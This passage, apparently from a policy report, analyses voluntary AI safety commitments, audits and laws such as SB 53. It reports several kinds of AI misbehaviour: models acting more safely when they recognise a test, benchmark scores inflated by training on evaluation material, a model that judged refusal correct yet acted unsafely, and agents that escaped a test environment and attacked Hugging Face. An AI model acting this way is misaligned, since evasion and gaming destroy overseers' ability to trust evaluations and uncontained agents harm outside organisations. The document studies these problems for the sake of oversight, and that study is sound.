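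The threat of a law also makes voluntary programmes harder to evaluate, because it affects companies whether or not they have joined. If they all cut pollution in response, participants and non-participants will look alike, and a researcher will conclude that the programme did nothing. The threat may explain some of the 36% reduction by companies outside the 33/50 programme, though Harrison notes that releases were falling before the programme existed and suspects other causes.

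The US nuclear power industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects power stations, and a government regulator can close them. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited the competition between them. Because the industry had several advantages at once, this one case can't show which of them made the difference.

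In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King draws a similar lesson from the wider research. To be effective, programmes need pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, as well as clear and impartial checks on compliance. The certification studies suggest that impartial checks are not enough if they cover only procedures.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

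The AI industry has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, so a researcher who wanted to repeat King and Lenox's study on the White House accord of September 2026 would have no counterpart to their emissions data. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in the United States, and they wrote that a similar study would be "almost impossible" in many industries.

The small number of AI companies also makes it hard to find a comparison group. Almost 9,000 eligible companies stayed out of the 33/50 programme, so the researchers could find good matches for the participants. The accord has six signatories, and few US companies outside it build comparable models. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to adopt a programme at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. An AI register could therefore show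 whether harm fell after a promise, but it would be less helpful than the chemical register in determining whether the promise was the cause.

An industry with few companies has an advantage in regulating itself, as the nuclear industry shows. Six companies can watch one another, and each knows that its failure could lead to a law that restricts all of them. But nuclear operators did not compete hard with each other, whereas AI companies are racing to release better models, and some of their rivals are in China, where the US Congress can't threaten them with legislation.

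AI products also change much faster than factories. A chemical plant reports on the same substances every year, so readers can compare its 1995 figure with its 1990 figure. An AI company may replace its main model several times in a year, and each new model can do things the last one could not. If misuse doubles after a release, the safeguards may be worse, or the model may be more useful to everyone, including criminals.

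A unit of measurement is also harder to choose for AI than for chemicals, which can at least be weighed. Even weight can be misleading. Releases in Canada's register fell by 30% by weight between 1993 and 1998 but rose by 9% once Harrison and a colleague adjusted for toxicity. Counts of AI incidents, such as OpenAI's 19, aren't adjusted for severity, so a breach of a health insurance database and a trivial mistake on a website each count as one.

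Other lessons carry over more easily. Companies tend to claim credit for what they were already doing, so progress on a promise should be counted from no earlier than the day they made it. Several signatories of the accord already had internal safety teams when they promised to set one up by the end of December 2026, so their meeting the deadline will prove little. The accord's auditors, who will check whether controls work as the company intended, may also have little effect. Auditors of that kind made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents at certified chemical plants, in an industry with twenty years of data.

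The model of volunteering under threat suggests that AI companies will make more promises when a law looks likely and keep fewer of those promises when it no longer does. Nobody has measured whether companies in Canada or Australia did less once a binding law became less likely there.

The accident study is the most encouraging result for AI. If Responsible Care did prevent accidents, a voluntary programme can work where failures are sudden, public and damaging to the whole industry. That describes AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers better than it describes sexual images of private individuals, since each image harms a single person and seldom makes the news. Companies would then have much more self-interest in preventing break-ins than in preventing these images.

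## Why do these instruments so rarely set measurable outcome standards?

European car makers promised to meet a numerical target for carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre, so everyone could see when they missed it. None of the codes and commitments for AI companies sets a comparable limit on how many people their products may help defraud or depict without consent. Companies and drafters give several reasons, including that serious harms are too rare to measure and that numerical targets encourage cheating. Critics suspect that companies don't want a number they could fail to meet. Each explanation fits some harms much better than others.

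### Rare failures take millions of trials to rule out

A tester who wants to show that a failure almost never happens has to run a great many trials. Suppose a product fails on a fixed share p of requests, and each request is independent of the others. The chance that n requests in a row all pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After such a clean run, the tester can reject any value of p that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains satisfies:

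(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. At one answer a minute, one person would need more than 25 years of full-time work to read three million answers. AI graders cost far less, but a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would still leave people with 300 false alarms to check.

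Existing tests are much smaller. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark uses 1,000 prompts for each kind of hazard. If a chatbot commits no violations on one hazard, the test shows only that its violation rate for that hazard is probably below 0.3%, which is three times the limit for the top grade.

If a type of disaster strikes at random, it takes about 300 years without one to show that it happens less than once a century on average. AI companies replace their models within months, so nobody could check a limit on such disasters by waiting to see whether one happens.

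But the calculation is an obstacle only for very low limits. Showing that a product meets a 1% limit takes about 300 trials without a failure, which a small team could run in a few days. Showing that a bad product misses it takes even fewer. If a product fails on 1% of abusive requests, the chance of two or more failures in ten tries is about 0.4%, so two failures would be strong evidence that the true rate is above the limit. Reuters' reporters got sexualised images from Grok with 45 of their first 55 prompts. The difficulty of measuring rare failures therefore doesn't explain why no code limits failures this common.

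### Models that recognise a test

Even three million clean trials would show little about real use if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model was scored on how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real use, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 a perfect score. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones.

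The researchers told the models to look for tests, so these scores don't show how often a model notices one unprompted. On that question, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites researchers who found internal signs of test recognition in a model on about 26% of the problems in a widely used coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

It is less clear that recognising a test changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) describes experiments in which models controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The gap may exaggerate the effect, because an obvious hazard could make a task both easier to refuse and easier to recognise as a test. In one task that involved pouring a liquid, the model wrote that the correct response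 might be to refuse, but then poured it.

Experiments give stronger evidence than such comparisons, but their results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one benchmark. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally so that it talked less about being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave.

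If models behave better when they recognise a test, even a moderate effect could make a numerical limit unreliable. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests when it thinks it is being tested and on 1% otherwise, and that it recognises 90% of tests but mistakes only 1% of real requests for tests. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.19%, while users would experience a rate of about 0.99%, about five times as high. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

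This problem affects tests much more than it affects counts of what happens in real use. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the break-in belongs in the count regardless of how the agent scored on earlier tests.

### Harm with several causes

Suppose a criminal writes messages with one company's chatbot, clones a voice with another company's software, and reaches the victim through a social network. The victim loses €10,000. To assign responsibility, an investigator might ask how much the victim would have lost without each product. If the criminal could have replaced any of the three with a rival's product, the victim would still have lost €10,000, so each company's share of the harm is zero. If the fraud needed all three, each company's share is €10,000, and the shares add up to €30,000. Neither result is a sensible basis for limiting the harm attributed to each company.

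AI developers made a similar argument when they negotiated the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential joint submission, they objected to listing large-scale discrimination as a risk that every developer of an advanced model must assess. They said that discrimination depends heavily on how customers use a model, which makes it especially difficult to measure in the model itself. This is partly right, because an employer's instructions and past hiring data can make a recruitment tool discriminate even if the underlying model showed little bias in tests.

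When several companies contribute to the same harm, it is hard to set an outcome standard for any one of them. A government can still set one for a whole country, as the US government did when it aimed to halve releases of 17 toxic chemicals. A standard can also limit what one product produces. When users asked Grok to undress someone in a photograph, Grok made the image and posted it on X, so nobody had to divide responsibility for the image among several AI companies.

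### Data that outsiders can't see

Companies hold most of the records needed for measurement, such as how many requests a product received and how many it refused. Few of their promises require them to share any of these records. Wang and colleagues add that some companies may lack the authority to release information they have shared with governments or with each other.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't have the data. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, developers said that they cannot directly access business customers' data, and asked the drafters to remove a reference to logging how those customers use a model. They suggested alternatives, such as scanning tools that customers could run themselves. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patient records would have good reason to prefer such tools.

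The developers' objection to reporting "model reach", which includes the size of a model's user base, is weaker. They argued that a popular model is not necessarily risky, but nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate without the number of users or requests.

The lack of a standard also partly explains the shortage of data. American factories report their toxic releases because the law requires it, while xAI, which had promised no limit on harmful images, had no reliable count of them for the separate Grok app. A company with no limit to meet has little reason to pay for a counting system, and may prefer not to have a record that could embarrass it. Missing data can justify starting with a requirement to count, but they don't explain why so few commitments include that requirement.

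### Who writes the text

A company that commits to a number can more easily be shown to have missed it. A court would struggle to decide that a promise of "robust" safeguards was false. But if a company promises to refuse 99.9% of abusive requests and refuses only 98%, customers may sue, a regulator may call the promise deceptive, and rivals can quote the figure in their sales pitches. A competitor that signed nothing faces none of these risks. Project DISCO's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an industry blog post about the third draft of the EU code, warned that regulatory overreach could put signatories at a disadvantage.

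The second draft of that code, from December 2024, included key performance indicators. In the joint submission, developers listed these indicators among their significant concerns. They also proposed replacing descriptions of all tests and their results with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model". A lobbying memo, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, argued that the indicators "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real safety. The next draft dropped all of the indicators.

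The indicators that the developers singled out were mostly about procedure rather than limits on harm. One was for a company to assess every six months whether it was following its own safety framework, and the developers wanted to reduce this to once a year. In one place they even asked the code to focus on "outcome-based security goals" instead of telling companies to store model weights on dedicated devices. Companies may prefer an outcome goal when the alternative is a specific measure that is expensive to carry out.

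The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the drafters' own reason, which is that they were avoiding unnecessary proxy terms and metrics because they wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent. The timing fits both explanations, and neither document shows which mattered more.

Campaigners think lobbying mattered a great deal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, based on insider interviews and lobby papers. The investigators found that developers attended workshops with the lead drafters, while some 350 other organisations could not attend and did not receive the minutes. In larger meetings, the other participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Google, however, complained that other groups heavily outnumbered developers.

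In one clear case of coordination described in the investigation, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that the code should treat large-scale, illegal discrimination as an optional risk, and the third draft did so. Euronews reported that the US government had also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

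The companies did not get everything they asked for. The final code still requires detailed test results, reports every six months on the most capable models, and clear responsibility for risk. The largest companies could probably meet these demands. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage judged that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements of that draft.

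Industry control over drafting can't fully explain the lack of measurable outcome standards. Platforms, advertisers and their trade associations wrote the first EU code on disinformation in 2018. The Sounding Board of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation Online, a separate group of media organisations, fact-checkers, academics and campaigners, reviewed it. In *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), the group complained that the code contained "no measurable objectives or KPIs". But independent experts wrote the EU's AI code of 2025, and it doesn't set a numerical limit on harm either.

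In both cases the companies could refuse to sign, so drafters who proposed a strict limit risked losing the companies it was meant to restrain. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a civil society representative who said the AI code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters wanted to offer "enough to get them to sign". Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and in the end it did not.

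The White House commitments of 2023 gave outsiders even less influence. Days after the announcement, Morar and Trivedi (2023) pointed out in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* that the text let the companies decide whether to consult civil society on safety standards. They found the companies' statements of intent reasonably detailed, but criticised the lack of timelines, audits and monitoring.

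These documents show companies resisting measurement and disclosure. In writing, developers objected to the cost, the exposure of trade secrets, and requirements that went beyond the AI Act. Fear of missing a target is a plausible motive, but it remains an inference because no company admits to it in these documents.

### Targets that stop measuring what they should

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Some AI tests are easy to exploit this way. In R-Judge, for example, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct.

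*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score of a program that always answers "unsafe". The program would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its answers would be correct, because 52.7% of the test records are unsafe. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. A company with a target for F1 could therefore get a respectable score from a program that can't distinguish them at all.

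A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. It combined the results of tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

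Many safety benchmarks closely track capability. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability scores, higher than the 67.5% average correlation between capability tests. A developer could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, a practice that has been called safetywashing.

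Some of these benchmarks are still useful despite the finding. A model that gives fewer dangerous medical answers is safer for its users, even if it improved only because it became more capable. But in that case, a promise to improve the score may require nothing the company wouldn't have done anyway. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test might track nothing at all.

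Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests meant to measure the same quality often ranked the models differently. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. The disagreement between safety tests may partly reflect real differences, because a word like "bias" covers several things.

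In the 2026 audit that examined R-Judge, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, looked the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish between a model that refuses a task and one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe. If a company could choose its own test, it could pick one on which its model scores well.

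Developers may improve a score by teaching a model about the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks, without mentioning that they might be in a test.

Goodhart's law is a good argument against making a single benchmark the legal limit, but a poor one for relying on process rules, because companies can game those too. A company can write a long risk assessment that changes nothing, or give outside testers only one afternoon with a model. Companies can also manipulate counts of real harm, for example by looking less hard for incidents, but the harm itself, such as money lost to fraud, occurs whatever the company reports.

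### When process rules make sense

Some harms are better suited to rules about process than to outcome standards. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide regulation into three types. Technology-based rules tell a company what equipment or methods to use. Performance-based rules set a result and let the company decide how to reach it, an idea that *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces to the Babylonian laws of Hammurabi. Management-based rules require a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them.

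The best choice depends on how easily the government can measure results and how varied the industry is. An industry counts as varied if its companies work in different ways or its technology changes quickly.

| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| Results are costly to measure | Technology rules | Management rules |

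Management rules suit cases where the government can neither measure the result nor say which technology would achieve it. Companies usually know more than the government about their own risks and can find cheaper solutions. They may also follow rules they wrote themselves more willingly.

Advanced AI fits this description in some respects. If the EU had specified a particular classifier design in 2023, developers might have had to keep using it after better ones appeared. Nobody can directly measure how much a model raises the chance of a biological attack, so it makes sense to require developers to look for dangerous abilities and plan for them.

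According to the paper, the regulator also has to make sure that companies take the public interest into account and then carry out their plans. Otherwise, companies "will likely not implement costly plans" in ways that serve public goals. Massachusetts, for instance, required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to follow the plans. Voluntary AI commitments are weaker still, because no regulator can require companies even to make a plan.

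American food safety rules show how regulation can cover both process and results. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal most dangerous microbes. From 1996, meat and poultry plants had to identify where contamination could occur during production, set a limit for each point, and keep records. Inspectors can read those records and take their own samples. A plant also breaks the rules if it ships contaminated food, even if its plan was good.

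Frontier safety frameworks resemble the first half of this system, in that companies identify dangers and choose limits. But for most harms, no AI code has an equivalent of the rule against shipping contaminated food.

### Which harms could have a limit now

Coglianese and Lazer recommend performance rules where results are easy to measure and technology changes quickly. Several harms from AI meet both conditions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, recommends mapping what can and cannot be measured. The table does this for six problems.

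| Problem | What someone could count now | What remains unknown | Main obstacle to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reporting of a security breach | Days from discovery to notification | Breaches that nobody discovers | Willingness |
| Sexualised images of real people | Share of test requests that produce an image | Number of people affected, and whether they consented | Willingness, for a limit on output |
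| Agents breaking into computers | Known break-ins per million tasks | Undetected break-ins | Access to company data |
| Fraud with AI tools | Reported losses in a country | Each product's contribution | Attribution |
| Help with biological weapons | Dangerous answers in tests | Effect on the chance of an attack | Measurement |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Misbehaviour in tests | Behaviour outside tests, and the chance of disaster | Measurement |

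Reporting deadlines are the clearest evidence that companies and governments could accept a numerical standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches before they signed the White House accord of September 2026. They already had to be able to meet that deadline in Europe, so difficulty in measuring delays cannot explain why the American text has none.

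A limit on sexualised images would need more work, because people would have to agree on a definition and a set of test requests, and someone would have to check the results. When Fontana and colleagues examined Grok's images, a human reviewer confirmed only 58% of those that an AI model had flagged. This is a reason to pay for human checks, but a limit on the share of abusive test requests that succeed is still feasible, because a few hundred requests are enough to check a limit of 1%.

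For break-ins, real use could supply the trials that testing cannot. If a company finds no break-ins in three million tasks carried out by its agents, the 3/n rule suggests a rate below one in a million, provided that the company would have noticed a break-in and that future tasks resemble these. The company would have to disclose the number of tasks and how it searched for break-ins.

Fraud losses can be counted, but they are harder to turn into a limit on any one company. Banks and police forces record the losses that victims report, so a government could set a national target without knowing which chatbot wrote which message. The figures would omit losses that victims don't report. A national target would also make the government and the whole industry jointly responsible, which would give each AI company less reason to act than a limit of its own.

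Outcome standards for biological weapons and loss of control are hard to set even when a company wants to be measured. The company could publish how often its model gives a dangerous answer, but it could not say how many deaths a lower rate would prevent. Anthropic had a milder form of this problem when its tests of biological knowledge were inconclusive. A standard could still limit the rate of dangerous answers, but whoever set the limit would have to do so without knowing how much danger it allowed.

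## How can a promise be made checkable or enforceable?

An outside audit is the quickest way to check a promise, because a company can agree to one without waiting for a court or a legislature. The six signatories of the White House accord, for example, have until the end of December 2026 to hire an auditor. An audit has no legal force of its own, but it can give directors, customers or a regulator better evidence than the company's word. How much better depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and who reads the result.

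### What an auditor would need

Each AI company currently negotiates its own contract with outside testers. The public rarely sees the terms, and the company can influence when the test happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a profession more like financial auditing. Several of them work for organisations that already test AI models or might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal, but they also describe in detail how audits fail.

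Some proposals would let auditors see how a company trains its models and allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. If a company claims that it monitors every experiment with a dangerous model, a tester with access only to the public product cannot check the claim. An auditor could pick 50 experiments at random, request the monitoring records for each, and ask the staff on duty what they did when an alarm went off. To protect trade secrets, access to the most sensitive files could be limited to a few members of the audit team, who would read them on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

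Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2 uses more confidential information and covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An auditor hired in December 2026 can therefore catch mistakes and some false claims, but can't guarantee that a company is telling the truth.

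The auditor also needs standards to judge the company against. Brundage and colleagues suggest the company's own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, and they want auditors to choose their own measurements instead of repeating the company's. That would strengthen audits under the accord, which only require an auditor to confirm that controls work as the company intended. But an auditor who finds that a safeguard fails 5% of the time still can't call this a breach unless someone has set an acceptable failure rate.

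How to pay auditors is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues recount that before the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, auditors depended on a few large clients for most of their income. AI auditors would start out in the same position. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, so an auditor who offended one of them could lose about a fifth of the market. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also want a public body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A regulator could go further by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself.

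Khan, of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that with so few developers, a government might do the audits faster and more independently. Brundage and colleagues had already argued that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that using private auditors avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. Still, the British and American AI institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

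Under the proposal, the company's board and executives would read the full report, regulators would read it in some cases, and the public would get a summary. Khan points out that if the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, nobody checks whether the company's public report is complete or whether it had good reasons for its redactions. She suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator in confidence, and that someone be assigned to settle disputes about redactions.

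An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An auditor might conclude that a company can contain its agents as long as they have no internet access. If an engineer then gives them access, the company could no longer cite the audit.

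### When a promise becomes a deceptive statement

Consumer protection law makes a public promise partly enforceable, even if the company never agreed to an audit. In the United States, a statement is usually considered deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company advertises that its staff watch every experiment when its managers know that nobody watches at weekends, it has made a false claim about its product's safety.

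California is testing this approach against OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued the company on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Hundreds of agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies.

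The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so Bonta could lose the argument about deception and still win the case. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the risky tests. OpenAI told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

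In the investigation, where the state could issue subpoenas, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta still accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents". He says OpenAI's replies consisted largely of blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

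Other plaintiffs are using similar laws. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the same Unfair Competition Law to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare these suits with earlier claims against Meta. Florida had sued in June and is using an advertisement in its case. The LinkedIn ad assured parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections", and the state argues that OpenAI's safety assurances were false, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

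Deception law works best against specific statements such as "always on", so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to make fewer of them. Honesty is also a complete defence to a deception claim. A company that warned that its agents sometimes break into other people's computers would not have deceived anyone, however often the agents did it.

Promises can also matter in negligence cases, even against companies that never made them. Courts often decide whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what others in its field do. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that if most developers test their models for hacking ability, and experts agree that they should, a victim could argue that a developer who skipped the tests was careless. But the victim must first suffer harm and then prove that the missing tests would have prevented it.

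### Laws that hold companies to their own text

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes the promise itself compulsory by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The governor signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The act also protects whistleblowers.

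SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025). That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on data centres, although penalties for several violations could add up.

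SB 53 does not define how much harm is too much. Suppose one company's framework promises not to release a model if more than 1% of attacks on it succeed, and another's promises "appropriate safeguards". If both release models on which 10% of attacks succeed, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The law therefore makes precise promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Companies can also change their frameworks later if they publish the new version. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then not violate it or lie about it.

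Legislators chose this design after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under the law in February 2026, when it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it was complying and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The dispute shows another difficulty with enforcing a company's own text, since the company can argue for whichever reading of an unclear sentence suits it best.

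Bonta's November complaint is against the same company, but its title page lists the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. One reason may be SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident. Under that definition, a loss of control is critical if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently caused neither.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. In June 2026 OpenAI cited both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of an emerging consensus, which it said Congress should adopt nationally. Khan responds that the existing state laws, voluntary commitments and EU code do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them would be a large project. Agreeing on even one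 term can take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

Companies may also challenge disclosure laws in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what data they trained on, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A law that requires only a safety framework, with secrets removed, is less open to this objection, but the public also learns less from it.

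### Should voluntary practice come first?

Wildeford argues that voluntary promises are a normal early stage of regulation. Companies try out practices, governments broker common pledges, the practices that work become industry standards, and legislators then make them compulsory. A legislature that skips these stages has to guess which rules will work. As an example of the risk, he cites the US law on environmental reviews, which was meant to protect the environment but has delayed clean energy projects for years. He also notes that existing laws cover many crimes committed with AI. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage voters, regulators fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on automated calls.

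SB 53 is good evidence that a voluntary practice can become law. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in 2023, other companies followed, and two years later California required all large developers to have one. But each company still sets its own limit under the law, a weakness carried over from the voluntary frameworks.

Aviation, Wildeford's main example, is a less clear case. He writes that airlines' voluntary standards later became the foundation of federal rules. Brundage and colleagues add that some certification became mandatory as early as 1926, and that industry leaders campaigned for it because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Voluntary practice and law therefore developed together for decades. Some of the most important changes came only after fatal accidents such as the Grand Canyon collision of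 1956, after which officials raised the standards sharply.

Wildeford also gives the case against waiting. Companies can abandon a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition gives each company a reason to cut corners, even if all would prefer a slower race. AI also develops faster than aviation did, and its worst accidents might leave no chance to learn from them. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, but a legislature might not survive some AI disasters or have time to respond. He concludes that promises are useful now and that binding rules will soon have to follow.

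Another objection is that a promise can delay legislation. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the governor that it intended to sign the EU's code of practice, which "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". It urged the state to avoid duplication. A company that operates on two continents has a fair interest in avoiding duplicate paperwork, but OpenAI was using a voluntary signature in Europe as a reason for fewer duties in America. The governor signed SB 53 the following month, so the letter caused no visible delay.

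Congress may pose the greater risk of delay. Under OpenAI's proposal of June 2026, a federal law would replace the state laws on frontier safety. It would require a government evaluation before release, which is more than SB 53 requires, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the company could release it if they missed their deadline. Days later, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block a release. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws before anyone has developed the federal evaluation methods. Developers would then be subject to neither state laws nor federal evaluations for some years. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill has not passed even though both OpenAI and Anthropic support it, so the companies' promises can't be the only reason Congress has not acted.

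### A worked example: telling the victims of a break-in

Legislators who wanted a real limit could start by limiting how long an organisation goes without knowing that an AI agent has broken into its computers. Until it knows, it can't change its passwords or warn its customers. The standard below is an illustration, and its figures are starting points for negotiation.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
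| Unit counted | One organisation whose system an AI agent altered without permission, or entered by getting past a password or other access control |
| Denominator | All such organisations in a quarter: those the company found, those that outsiders reported, and an estimate of those that everyone missed |
| Data source | Network logs of every agent session, stored where neither the company's staff nor its agents can edit them, and a public address for complaints |
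| Sampling method | The checker reads a random tenth of the sessions in which an agent contacted a computer outside its approved list |
| Threshold | At least 90% of the organisations receive a notice within seven days of the break-in |
| Independent checker | An auditor whom the regulator chooses and pays from a levy on all developers |
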